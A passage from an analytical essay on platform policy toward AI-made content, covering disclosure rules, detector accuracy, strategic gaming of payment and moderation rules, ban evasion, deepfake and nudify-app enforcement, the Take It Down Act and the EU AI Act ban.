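Without a disclosure rule, the platform labels any AI use it detects and punishes nobody, so the payoff from an AI-made post is (1 − γ)·[β·a·v + (1 − β)·v] − g.

This example uses the values from Wu, Zhang and Mehra's figures (γ = 0.3, c = 0.5, β = 0.6 and k = 0.8) and assumes that an AI-made post costs 0.15 and is as good as a handmade one (v = 1). Without the rule, the 83% of creators with a above 0.17 use AI. The detector misses 40% of their posts, so a third of all posts on the platform are unlabelled AI work. With the rule and a penalty of 0.23, no creator gains by hiding AI use. The half of creators with a above 0.5 use AI and declare it, and the other half work by hand.

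The platform's revenue rises by about 11%, from 0.24 to 0.26 per creator. It earns more from the third of creators who switch to working by hand, because viewers value a handmade post at 1 and valued those creators' AI posts at only 0.6 on average. It loses a smaller amount on the half of creators whose posts now always carry a label.

### Why disclosure pays only in a middle range

The table repeats the calculation for AI tools of different quality, each time with the penalty that earns the platform most.

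| | AI quality 0.4 | AI quality 1 | AI quality 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators using AI, no rule | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| Creators using AI, with rule | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Platform revenue, no rule | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Platform revenue, with rule | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Creators' profit, no rule | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| Creators' profit, with rule | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.77 |

With these costs, the platform gains from the rule when AI quality is between 0.5 and about 1.37. If AI posts are poor enough, nobody makes them and the rule has no effect. If they are twice as good as handmade ones, everybody makes them, and the rule only makes viewers discount good posts.

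The rule's value also depends on how much AI lowers the cost of making a post. If an AI-made post cost 0.43 instead of 0.15, the range of AI quality where the rule is worthwhile would shrink to between 0.9 and 1.1, because few creators would be tempted to use AI and the rule would have little to correct. At a quality of 1.2, the rule is worthwhile only if an AI-made post costs between about 0.04 and 0.36. When AI is almost free, even creators whose viewers dislike it keep using it, so the rule moves few of them back to handmade work and labels all the rest. Generation is already close to free for text and images, which suggests that the range may be closing for them.

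The platform's best penalty also changes with AI quality. In this example it rises from 0.23 at a quality of 1 to 0.43 at 1.3, then stays there for a while as the platform lets some creators hide. Above about 1.63 the platform would earn more without the rule, so the best penalty is zero.

Creators as a group lose whenever the rule has any effect, by 17% in the middle column. Working by hand pays the same as before and both ways of using AI pay less, so no creator can do better than before. A creator who declares AI use gives up the 40% chance that the platform would have missed it, and one who hides it now also faces the penalty and the loss of trust. The platform's gain comes partly from creators who now spend 0.50 on a post that used to cost them 0.15.

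The model leaves out harm, so it counts a declared AI video of a fake air strike as a good post if viewers like it. It also assumes that the detector makes as many mistakes with handmade posts as with AI ones, and that wrongly flagged creators always win a free appeal. With β at 0.6, 40% of handmade posts would need that appeal. If nobody could appeal and the platform treated those posts as hidden AI, every creator working by hand in the example would lose money on average. If the detector wrongly flagged only 1% of handmade posts, a typical creator working by hand would lose less than 4% of their profit. The result therefore depends on reliable appeals, which the faceless creators say they lack.

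### When a more accurate detector earns the platform less

In the middle column, a better detector partly substitutes for a disclosure rule. Without the rule, the platform's revenue rises with accuracy and reaches 0.26 with a perfect detector, the same as it earns under the rule with a detector that is right 60% of the time. Once the detector catches more than about 83% of AI use, the platform needs no penalty, because the loss of viewers' trust is enough to stop people hiding that they used AI.

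When AI is very good, the effect reverses. Without the rule, at an AI quality of 2, raising detection accuracy from 60% to 90% cuts the platform's revenue from 0.42 to 0.36. Each additional post the detector catches gets a label, which makes viewers enjoy it less.

A 2025 paper by Jieteng Chen, Tony Ke and Jiwoong Shin on designing detection algorithms reached a related conclusion. According to Chaimanowong's summary, the most accurate detector of AI-made content does not necessarily give the platform the best outcome. The paper's subtitle mentions consumer inference and creator incentives. The following hypothetical example shows how incentives can matter even if AI posts are no better than human ones. Suppose half of all posts are AI-made. One detector catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 1% of handmade posts, so it is right 79.5% of the time. A stricter one catches 90% and wrongly flags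 20%, so it is right 85% of the time.

A creator who won't use AI might spend 0.50 on a post and receive 0.70 for it, or 0.35 if the post is labelled as AI. The expected profit is just under 0.20 under the first detector and 0.13 under the stricter one. A creator who could make 0.15 elsewhere would stay under the first detector and leave under the stricter one. The stricter detector would label posts more accurately, but the platform would have fewer handmade ones. Accuracy gives equal weight to mislabelled human posts and missed AI posts, but only mislabelling human posts drives away the people the platform is trying to keep.

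### How sure a platform should be before it withholds pay

In most of these cases, detection and incentives are therefore parts of a single policy, because a payout rule needs some way to identify the content that loses pay. How accurate the detector must be depends on what withholding pay achieves. Under the cost rule set out earlier, the threshold for acting rises with the damage a mistake does and falls with the harm the sanction prevents.

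Music fraud is the best case for withholding pay. When somebody uploads AI tracks and has bots stream them, the harm is mostly the money that goes to the fraudster instead of other musicians, and withholding pay prevents nearly all of it. If wrongly withholding a musician's pay is as bad as paying a fraudster, a service should withhold pay when the probability of fraud is above 0.5. Deletion prevents little more of that harm, and an innocent musician also loses the recording's audience. If wrongly deleting a track is nine times as bad as failing to stop a fraudster, the threshold for deletion is 0.9. Tidal therefore needs to be much surer than YouTube about the same track, at least if it is acting against fraud. A service that objects to AI music as such would count the harm differently.

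War footage is close to the worst case for withholding pay, because the harm comes from what viewers believe and the video stays up. If discouraging later fakes prevents only a tenth of the harm, the threshold is the 0.91 calculated earlier, so X would need strong evidence to impose a sanction that does little for viewers.

Under the cost rule, withholding pay has one advantage over removing content, because a platform can return the money. A news video wrongly removed for a day is no longer timely when it returns, but a creator who gets withheld money a month later has lost only the use of it, provided they could pay the rent in the meantime. If refunds halved the cost of a mistake in the music example, the threshold would fall from 0.5 to 0.33. This supports holding disputed earnings in reserve until an appeal is over. A platform that caps its false positives, as Jabarian and Imas suggest,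 could set a looser cap for temporary payment holds than for deletion.

A platform also has more time to decide about money than about a post. To protect viewers, it has to check an upload within minutes. Payment comes weeks later, when the platform can look at everything the account has posted, and it needs to check only accounts due money. Meta handles hundreds of billions of posts and comments a quarter, but it paid about 16.2 million accounts on Facebook in all of 2025. When the penalty is small, deterring the ten-cent poster requires catching 90% of violations, which may be unrealistic for every upload but feasible for accounts about to be paid. Late detection deters just as well as early detection if the platform can cancel pay for views that have already happened.

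One argument that a detector adds little comes from Chaimanowong, who finds that even a platform with an AI-origin detector would choose a bonus scheme not very different from the one based on earnings alone. But that result concerns which creators to reward for variety, in a model where no post does harm. A platform that wants to stop paying for posts about fake disasters still has to identify those posts.

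## How posters adapt to detectors and to payment rules

Critics of moderation often argue that when one kind of post is removed, posters find a version that no rule covers. Posters can also adapt to the conditions in payment rules, so this argument favours incentives only if payment rules are harder to get around than classifiers, or if getting around them results in less harm.

### When the rule changes the posts

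*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats the problem as a game in which a designer publishes a classifier and each person to be classified may then alter their input at a cost. The designer wants to classify people by their original inputs, while the people want to be accepted at the lowest cost. In the paper's opening example, a school uses the number of books in a family's home to predict how well a child will do. The prediction is good until parents learn about the rule and fill the attic with unread books.

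In the model, acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so a person gains 2 by being accepted instead of rejected. They change their input x into an accepted input y whenever the cost of the change, c(x, y), is less than 2. When the input is a post, the gain is the pay the person receives for it.

Suppose a platform scores videos from 0 to 100 for originality, thinks that those above 60 deserve pay, and pays $10 each. Editing a video to look more original costs 50 cents a point, so posters will raise a score by up to 20 points to get paid. If the cut-off is 60, someone whose video starts at 45 can spend $7.50 to reach it and still make $2.50. The platform therefore pays for every video that started above 40.

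Hardt and colleagues propose setting the cut-off higher to allow for this editing. At a cut-off of 80, only videos that start above 60 are worth editing, so the platform pays the people it meant to pay.

| Pay per video | Cost of one point | Points worth buying | Cut-off needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 50 cents | 20 | 80 |
| $10 | 25 cents | 40 | 100 |
| $10 | 10 cents | 100 | None on the scale |
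| $1 | 10 cents | 10 | 70 |

If AI tools make the edits cheap enough, no cut-off works. The platform then has to make the edits dearer or the prize smaller. So pay and detection interact: the more a platform pays people for passing a test, the less the test tells it. (A $1 payment is still no use to a creator who spends $8 on a video.)

The higher cut-off also costs honest creators money, since someone whose video starts at 70 deserves the pay but now has to spend $5 to get it. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) calls this a "social burden" and adds that gaming can be easier for one group than for another. Bulk posters probably have the advantage here. If learning what the scoring rewards takes $200 worth of trial uploads, the cost is 20 cents a video for someone who makes 1,000 a year and $5 a video for someone who makes 40.

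Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to set the cut-off when the cost of a change depends only on one value for the original version and another for the changed version, as it does with a price per point. For arbitrary costs, they proved that even getting close to the best classifier is computationally intractable. They tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when people gamed only a little and the researchers' cost estimates were somewhat wrong.

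A classifier is harder to game when it looks for something the harm depends on. A spammer can get an email past the filter by removing the malware link, but the email is then worthless to the spammer. A poster who misspells a hashtag to avoid detection loses nothing, and the post is as harmful as before.

### Better work, or the look of it

Some of the changes people make in response to a rule are improvements. For example, a person whose templated videos stop earning might start making better ones. Hardt and colleagues assume that every change is an attempt to game the rule, but Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when a rule can lead people to improve.

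In their example, a teacher sees a test score and a homework score. Students can study, which raises both, or they can cheat on the test or copy the homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each score, while an hour of either trick adds 3 points to only one. Three hours of studying add 6 points to both scores, but the two tricks take four hours to do the same, so a teacher who weights the scores sensibly can get students to study. If each trick added 5 points an hour, the same gain would take only 2.4 hours of cheating and copying, and no weighting would get students to study.

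In general, with s for what an hour of studying adds to a score and t for what an hour of the matching trick adds, the teacher can succeed when

s₁/t₁ + s₂/t₂ ≥ 1

The sum is 4/3 in the first case and 4/5 in the second. Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that if no weighted sum of the scores can motivate the honest work, no more elaborate formula that rewards higher scores can either. A platform therefore can't solve this problem by feeding the same signals into a more complex model.

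A platform can discourage faking by adding a signal. Suppose a video platform pays by views and viewer ratings, and a dollar spent on bots or bought ratings raises its measure 2.5 times as much as a dollar spent on careful reporting. Matching what $1 of careful reporting does for both measures then takes $0.40 of bots and $0.40 of bought ratings, so the tricks are cheaper. A third measure, such as how many viers come back a month later, raises the total to $1.20 if faking it takes a separate trick of the same strength, which makes careful reporting cheaper. But a bot network that watches, rates and returns would fake all three at once for $0.40.

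*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) adds uncertainty by modelling people who choose between an easy trick that may fail and an improvement that takes more effort. Those just short of the cut-off gamble on the trick, and if improvement takes enough effort, so does everyone else who acts at all. Moving the cut-off changes who does what, but which of these patterns holds depends only on the relative effort and effectiveness of the two options. Generative AI has reduced the effort for both, since it can produce many variations of a template and also clean up a careful reporter's audio, and it isn't obvious which reduction is larger.

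### What posters did when platforms removed posts

Instagram blocked searches for several hashtags that promoted eating disorders and put warnings on others. *Thyghgapp* (2016) examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that people had switched to misspelled versions of the moderated tags, and that the misspellings grew more complex over time. Communities that used them showed 15–30% more participation and support, and their posts contained more about self-harm. This doesn't prove that the restrictions made anyone worse, because the most committed members had the most reason to learn the new spellings and would have gathered under the new tags anyway.

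Word lists have since become less useful. According to *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026), much of the meaning in these videos now lies in images and sounds, and it changes so quickly that datasets soon go out of date. Loosening the rules is not a solution, since *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) links weaker moderation on X to echo chambers that promote anorexia.

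Coded language may also be less common than these cases suggest. In *From #Dr00gtiktok to #harmreduction* (2025), researchers mapped the hashtags TikTok users put on videos about drugs and found that most were plain. Tags about recovery connected groups that otherwise had little contact. A ban on drug words would cut those connections, so it would also harm people who never tried to evade it.

Banned posters can also come back under new accounts. *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (2022) covers 8,551 pairs of Wikipedia accounts, each a banned account and its replacement. The replacements had similar usernames, edited similar pages and added similar text. Given a replacement, a model nearly always ranked the right banned account first. But the data includes only pairs that somebody had identified, so it misses anyone who changed their habits enough to escape notice.

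Habit is a weaker clue in large operations that people run from scripts. Meta removed 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centres in 2025, about 30,000 a day. At 30 cents each, more than the typical price of a fake verification, replacing them all would cost the whole industry about $3.3 million.

AI-origin detectors lose accuracy even when posters aren't trying to evade them. People move to newer generators because the output is better, and a detector trained on older output may not recognise it. A RoBERTa detector trained on GPT-2 text could catch text from 2025 models only by also flagging a great deal of human writing. AI content that someone has edited is also generally harder to detect. But commercial detectors have kept up with newer models on text written from short prompts, presumably because the companies keep retraining them. For text, the decline therefore seems to be a reason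 to keep retraining detectors rather than abandon them.

### Where banned communities go

In the Great Ban of June 2020, Reddit closed about 2,000 communities for hate and toxicity. Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*, followed nearly 17,000 regulars of the 15 most popular banned communities and a similar number of regulars from ordinary communities such as r/politics. About 15.6% of the regulars from banned communities stopped commenting, compared with 1.8% of the others. Those who stayed became 4.1% less toxic on average. About 5% became more than 70% more toxic, but they weren't especially active and got little response.

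After the ban, regulars of the banned communities did not comment more elsewhere on Reddit. Their comments outside those communities fell from 8.2 million in the seven months before the ban to 5.6 million in the seven months after. The comparison group's comments fell nearly as steeply, so the ban explains little of the drop.

Some communities left Reddit altogether. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) traces r/The_Donald and r/Incels to the standalone websites they set up after Reddit acted against them. Both communities had fewer active users, newcomers and posts after the move. The people who moved had been among the more active members, and even they posted less. But The_Donald's users became more hostile toward their usual targets, such as Democrats.

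On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Within a week MrDeepfakes, a notorious site for sexual deepfakes, shut down after a service provider dropped it. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, counted weekly activity on three other sites until the end of September 2025. They used each site's other pornographic categories to estimate what would have happened without the vote and the shutdown. Sharing of deepfakes and requests for them rose above the estimates, and the increase lasted.

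Some of this may have had nothing to do with the law or the shutdown. On one site the rise began beforehand, and better image generators would increase the number of deepfakes without much affecting other pornography. MrDeepfakes was also smaller than its reputation suggested, with 1,880 contributors by an earlier count, while two of the other sites had more than 10,000 each in comparable categories. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence that the three sites were taking anything down, so their study covers only the announcement of a law and the loss of one site, and can't show what enforcement would do.

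Former Reddit members lost much of their audience by leaving, but people who share deepfakes already had larger sites to go to, where they were welcome.

### What posters did when the money changed

Long before generative AI, YouTube creators had ways to earn money outside the platform. In *Characterizing Alternative Monetization Strategies on YouTube*, Hua, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) searched the descriptions of 71 million videos posted up to 2019 for links to donation pages, products, affiliate schemes and cryptocurrency wallets. They compared 479 far-right and anti-feminist channels with other channels of similar age, subject and popularity.

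| Source of income | Fringe channels | Matched channels |
|---|---|---|
| Any outside source | 68% | 56% |
| Donations through services such as Patreon | 48% | 28% |
| Products linked to the channel | 17% | 11% |
| Cryptocurrency | 11% | 2% |

Hua and colleagues could track the Patreon pages of 97 fringe channels, which had earned a median total of $5,540 on the site. For the 58 with a Bitcoin or Ethereum address, the median was $1,155. The researchers didn't observe which channels YouTube had demonetised, so they can't show that this money replaced lost advertising income. Fringe channels may just have more devoted fans.

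Later studies reviewed by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that creators and sites under financial pressure switched to fringe advertising networks, cryptocurrency or other sources of income. In their reading, cutting off money has had a limited deterrent effect.

Posts that are cheap to make need less outside income to stay profitable after a platform stops paying. A post that costs ten cents to make needs only eleven cents, whereas one that costs $8 needs more than $8. But people donate to hosts they feel they know, and someone who runs forty anonymous pages of AI images has few followers of that kind. Withholding pay should therefore hurt slop farms more than political channels with a loyal following. The exceptions are farms that use their audience for something else, as PH News Now may have done by collecting parents' details.

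Payout rules have no effect on advertisers, who pay the platform. For example, Meta removed over 344,000 advertisements for apps that make fake nude images between November 2025 and January 2026. The companies behind these apps earn their money from customers.

Other posters keep getting paid by meeting a platform's conditions without doing what the conditions are meant to encourage. As described earlier, some concentrate bot streams on fewer songs to pass Spotify's minimum, and others take over X accounts that already qualify for payment. Deezer now pulls AI tracks that nobody has streamed for six months or whose streams look fraudulent, according to *The moment half your uploads are made by nobody*, an article by the design agency ZURB. A single play would get a track past the first condition, so Deezer has to rely on the second, which requires detecting fake listeners. Hard figures on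 how many posters do this are scarce, which leaves a gap in the case for incentives.

### How artists responded

Honest creators also adapt, and researchers have measured their responses better than those of slop farms. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* studies two natural experiments in China, neither of which involved a payment rule. In one, uploads on Lofter fell by more than 15% after the platform launched an AI image generator, according to the Marketing Science Institute's *Adopt AI Too Fast, Lose Your Best Creators* (2026), a summary of a talk by Runshan Fu, one of the researchers. Lofter withdrew the tool within a month, but the decline lasted at least six months.

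Popular artists and those who also posted elsewhere cut back most. Only 7% of the complaints that Fu's team analysed were about how the tool worked, and the rest were about being replaced, poor quality and copyright. Artists seem to have reacted to what they expected their work to be worth in future, and a platform can change that expectation without changing what it pays.

The gain on Graffiti Kingdom, which banned AI art, was smaller. Fu said in a talk that it lasted about two months. Fu's team later estimated that it lasted six months but was only 2% to 3%. On these figures, alienating artists hurts a platform more than reassuring them helps it.

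Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, found something similar on DeviantArt, an American art site. In November 2022, DeviantArt added an image generator and made members' work available for AI training by default. Digital artists then published 21% fewer works relative to members who post handmade crafts, but the quality of their published works stayed the same. Image generators were spreading widely that autumn and threatened digital artists far more than craft makers, so the 21% drop may partly be a reaction to AI in general.

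Banning AI doesn't always bring people back. *Unraveling the Impact* reports that after the programming site Stack Overflow barred answers written with ChatGPT, its answers got more upvotes, but users posted fewer questions and answers, and the number of first-time contributors seems to have fallen. Some users may have taken their questions to ChatGPT instead.

### Whether incentives can be gamed

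A change that applies equally to everyone is hard to game. When curl stopped paying for bug reports, people had no condition left to fake and could only stop reporting or continue for other reasons. But a platform that pays only some posters is setting a test. Under models of strategic classification, posters will fake what the test rewards when the gain exceeds the effort, just as they would to get past a classifier that removes posts.

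Posters have less to gain from evading a payment test than from evading a removal classifier. Suppose a post earns $10 in pay and also attracts followers worth $3 to its owner. Evading removal saves the full $13, while evading the payment test saves only the $10, because the post attracts followers either way. If each point of disguise costs 50 cents, the poster would buy up to 26 points to avoid removal but only 20 to keep the pay. The drawback is that a post that fails the payment test stays up.

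The other advantage is slower feedback. Hardt and colleagues argue that keeping a classifier secret is unreliable because outsiders can work out the rule from its decisions. Someone who uploads dozens of videos a day and sees at once which ones vanish has plenty of decisions to learn from. A platform that judges a whole account once a month, just before paying it, reveals much less. But honest creators also learn less. Kleinberg and Raghavan warn that secrecy favours insiders who know how a system works, and YouTube's faceless creators are outsiders in this sense, unsure what they would have to fix.

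What posters do next matters more than whether they do something. The table gives a judgement on each response, based on the evidence above.

| Response | Effect on the harm | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Coded words and images | Little change for people who know the code | Support groups that use the banned words |
| A new account | Returns once the account finds an audience | Moderators, and newcomers who face stricter checks |
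| A move to another site | Depends on the audience there | The people whom the posts target |
| Outside income | Little change | Donors or customers |
| Faked audiences | Little change | Honest creators who share the same pool of money |
| Dropping the harmful part | Falls | The poster |
| Posting less | Falls, if the posts were harmful | The poster, and viewers if the posts were good |

Detectors and payment rules work best when the easiest way for posters to comply is to stop posting harmful content. X's rule on war videos falls short of this, because a poster can comply by adding an inconspicuous AI label and keep posting fake videos of air strikes.

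## Harmful content that is not made for money

Withholding pay deters only people who want the platform's money. Governments, vengeful ex-partners, sincere believers and teenagers also post harmful material, and many of them earn nothing from it. The expected-gain model can cover them with two more terms. Let w be what each view is worth to the poster apart from pay, such as a voter swayed. Let s be what the poster gets from making and sending the post, even if the platform takes it down before anyone sees it. Then

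Expected gain = (r + w)·v·(1 − p(1 − q)) + s − c − p·L

As before, r is the pay per view, v the number of views, p the chance of detection, q the share of views that arrive before removal, c the cost of the post and L the loss if caught. A payout rule changes only r. Removal and lower ranking also reduce what the poster gets from w, but they don't affect s. Someone who posts mainly for s responds only to a higher cost or a harsher penalty.

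### Sorting by motive

| Motive | What the poster gets | What a platform can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Money for views (r) | Every term except w and s |
| Persuasion | An audience that may change its mind (w) | Reach (v), detection (p and q), the cost of new accounts (c) |
| Cruelty | The target's distress, sometimes with onlookers (w and s) | Whether the target sees the post, then p, q and L |
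| Sexual exploitation | Images to keep, trade or sell (mostly s) | p, q and L, and c if it controls the tools |
| Compulsion | Relief, or a habit (s) | c, through delays and prompts |
| Belief | The sense of having told people the truth (w and s) | Reach, and c for elaborate posts |

People who post harmful content often fit several rows of the table. For sexual deepfakes alone, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro review research that identifies financial gain as a leading motive, along with curiosity, power, revenge and the wish to demean and silence victims. A platform can't tell a poster's motives from a file, so the table is more useful for predicting a policy's effects than for judging a post.

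A salaried troll posts for money, but the motive of the employer, who wants to persuade people, matters more because the employer decides whether the posting continues. Ending revenue sharing doesn't affect the salary, but reducing the accounts' reach may affect the employer's decision. Suppose the employer pays $1,000 a month for posts that get 100,000 views, or one cent a view. If the platform cuts the accounts' reach by 90%, each view costs ten cents, and the employer may decide to spend the money elsewhere.

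A sincere believer who also earns from views is harder to classify. Suppose the believer makes the post that costs ten cents and earns $10, with 30% detection and the other numbers as before, and values the audience at another $3. The expected gain is $9.48 with pay and $1.88 without it, so the believer would keep posting without pay. If each post costs $8 to make, losing the pay turns an expected gain of $1.58 into a loss of $6.02. Cutting off pay would therefore end this person's $8 researched videos but not their ten-cent memes.

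A teenager who makes a fake sexual image of a classmate may show it to a dozen friends in a group chat. The platform then has no pay to withhold and hardly any reach to cut. According to *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), nearly 90 schools in 28 countries have reported such cases since 2023, with at least 600 identified victims. Parents, schools and the police control most of the penalties the teenager could face. How hard the image is to make depends on the company that runs the image-making app.

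### Why sexual images have to come down

Removing child sexual abuse material (CSAM), or sexual images published without the subject's consent, helps the person pictured even if it doesn't deter the poster, because every view injures that person again. If leaving such an image up is 19 times as bad as wrongly hiding a harmless one, a platform should hide any image with more than a 5% chance of being abusive to minimize expected harm. Reporting the poster to the police requires much stronger evidence because it can ruin an innocent person.

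Matching against databases of known files suits child sexual abuse material well, because people share the same images for years. According to Meta, Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent more than 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation in the last quarter of 2025 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. More than 2 million concerned photos and videos that users had shared or re-shared. Over 660,000 concerned inappropriate interactions with children, such as soliciting images from them, where there may be no known file to match.

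Even after someone reports a newly generated image, matching may catch a cropped copy of it but not a second fake of the same person in a different pose. In *Your generative AI product is evolving fast*, Potapov therefore asks AI companies to test their systems on previously unknown CSAM as well as known files. She writes that some offenders already sell custom generators.

A company that runs a generator can look for abuse earlier, when the user makes the request. NCMEC received more than 30,000 reports in 2025 of people trying to generate CSAM from uploaded images or written prompts, according to Medeiros and colleagues. Police have arrested several people who used xAI's Grok for this, in some cases after reports from X, as Mike Masnick recounts on Techdirt. But nobody monitors requests to a model that runs on the user's own computer. Over 165 days in 2025, Medeiros and colleagues found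 4chan users sharing 156 small add-on files that train image models to reproduce 141 female celebrities. Twenty photographs can be enough to make such a file.

Images of adults pose a further difficulty because a classifier can recognise nudity but cannot tell whether the person consented. The law therefore relies on the person in the picture to come forward.

### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act's criminal ban took effect in May 2025, and its duties on platforms took effect on 19 May 2026. According to WilmerHale's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live* (2026), platforms must offer a clear way to request removal, take an image down within 48 hours of a valid request, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Like matching, the duty to find copies doesn't cover new fakes, so a victim may have to file a new request for each one.

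The evidence on compliance covers reporting forms more than removals. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* reviewed 16 platforms and found some way to report these images on all but Apple's App Store. Some forms were hard to find, and Bluesky's required an account. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the platforms' duties, wrote to 12 nudify sites that appeared to have no removal process and warned of penalties of up to $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026). It also runs a site where victims can report platforms that miss the deadline.

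A reporting form doesn't guarantee that a platform will remove an image. In a 2024 audit, researchers posted 50 AI-made nudes of invented people on X, then reported 25 as copyright violations and 25 as non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 in the copyright group, according to Techopedia. Indicator says that X's reporting mechanism failed to get the flagged images removed. Copyright claims already carried legal consequences for platforms, and the Act now attaches some to nudity reports too, so the 2024 audit doesn't show how X handles nudity reports today.

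The Act may also push platforms to remove too much. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford told Indicator that short deadlines, large fines and immunity for good-faith mistakes create a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic. Under the cost rule, a platform's best removal threshold is close to zero, because a wrong removal costs it almost nothing and a miss may cost $53,088. Pfefferkorn worries that people will misuse reports against trans people, sex workers and political speech.

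The immunity has limits, which weakens her argument a little. ZwillGen's *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* (2026) notes that the immunity seems to require some assessment of the facts. But the law firm also finds it unclear whether a completed form is enough to make a request "valid" or whether the image must actually be non-consensual. A platform that can't settle a dispute about consent in 48 hours still has a strong incentive to delete the image.

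Criminal law can raise L far above what a platform can impose. In May 2026 prosecutors charged two men with posting deepfakes of about 140 women between them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*. Each faces up to two years in prison if convicted. One man's albums had drawn millions of views, but the announcement mentions no payment to either man. American authorities also seized two domains that published fakes of famous women, the Council of Europe reports.

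The odds of prosecution still look tiny. Two of the sites that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied had about 22,000 contributors to their deepfake and related sections. If prosecutors charged two of them and each got a two-year sentence, the average would be about an hour and a half per contributor. This is a crude estimate, since some contributors live abroad or posted nothing illegal, but it fits Medeiros and colleagues' observation that many forum members knew the laws and weren't worried about them.

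### Nudify apps and the firms they depend on

Nudify apps turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, typically for paid credits. The teenager earns nothing from the picture, but the app's owner wants customers. Medeiros and colleagues found links to 54 commercial apps on Reddit, and promotional posts and referrals were common. So people who post for their own reasons can still help sell someone else's product.

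The same is true of pages about politicians. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to sexual deepfakes. Manipulated images of eight members, all women, were online. Another 22 members appeared on "gateway" pages, which use the politician's name to attract visitors and put a link to a nudify app beside the politician's biography or portrait.

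These businesses also buy advertising, which platforms can act against. Besides removing the 344,000 ads between November 2025 and January 2026, Meta sent cease-and-desist letters to 46 companies. The number of removals doesn't show how many ads got through. Indicator counted more than 25,000 that ran on Meta's platforms during 2025, and a later audit, *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* (2026), found at least 11,336 more from February 2026.

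Meta eventually removed 85.7% of that second group, but removal comes too late for people who have already seen an ad. Just over half of the group, 5,909 ads, promoted websites or publishers that Indicator had already reported to the company. Meta could block those ads using a list of names, without a better classifier.

Advertisers treat their accounts as disposable. In June 2025 Meta sued the Hong Kong maker of an app called CrushAI, which had run more than 87,000 ads from at least 135 Facebook pages, according to The Next Web (2026). Claims Journal's *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI 'Nudify' Ads from China, NGO Says* (2026) reports that the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, traced other ads to GatherOne, one of 11 official agents for Meta's advertising in China. An agent has a contract to lose, so its L should be much higher than a throwaway page's if Meta is willing to end the contract.

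Ars Technica's *This is the AI men actually use* (2026) reports that the same group found 332 ads containing CSAM, some made from photographs of real children. The OECD's *Meta Platforms Ran Hundreds of AI-Generated Child Abuse Ads* (2026) reports that the ads reached over 29,000 users, or roughly 90 per ad, so a count of only popular ads would have missed them.

Platforms can make it harder for offenders to start again by telling each other whom they have caught. In early 2025, Meta shared more than 3,800 nudify web addresses with other firms through Lantern, an industry programme for exchanging warnings. Potapov, whose organisation runs Lantern, credits it with supporting more than 350,000 enforcement actions against all kinds of child exploitation.

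Payment and hosting firms could also help curb harmful content by refusing to serve the sites that produce it. In a hypothetical example, a nudify site spends 20 cents on advertising to attract each visitor and one cent on a free sample picture. One visitor in 50 buys a $20 subscription, so the site earns 40 cents per visitor and makes a profit of 19 cents. If card companies withdraw and only a tenth of those buyers would pay in cryptocurrency, revenue falls to four cents and the site loses 17 cents per visitor. It would have to stop advertising, though it could still make three cents from each person who found it unprompted. Casual newcomers, such as the teenager, would be less likely to come across it.

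Such pressure has had mixed results. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite Civitai, a site where people share image models, as an example of a platform that switched to cryptocurrency after mainstream payment firms withdrew. Yet Medeiros and colleagues treat Civitai's policy on real people's likenesses as evidence that hosts can act effectively. MrDeepfakes closed for good when it lost a service provider, but activity on other sites rose.

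### The first days of the EU ban

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, as well as systems that make CSAM. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* quotes Commissioner Henna Virkkunen as saying that removing content after the harm is done is "not nearly enough".

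Mantzarlis and a co-author found in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (2026) that nine of the ten most-visited nudify sites were still open to users in Germany and Italy on the first morning of the ban. The ten sites had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide traffic. The site that was no longer open came under Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). The Austrian Greens complained in *9 von 10 der größten Nudify-Plattformen trotz EU-Verbot weiter online* (2026) that Austria had not yet named an authority to enforce the ban. These early reports are weak evidence of what the ban will achieve in a year.

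Proving a breach is harder than finding the sites. Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a photorealistic picture of a person who doesn't exist, to avoid harming a real one. None rejected the picture because of its content, and six returned a nude for free. But the ban protects identifiable people, so the test can't show that any site broke it. The sites' main safeguard seems to be a box where users confirm that they have consent. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators need either full access to how the sites process pictures or a legal way to test them with images that volunteers donate.

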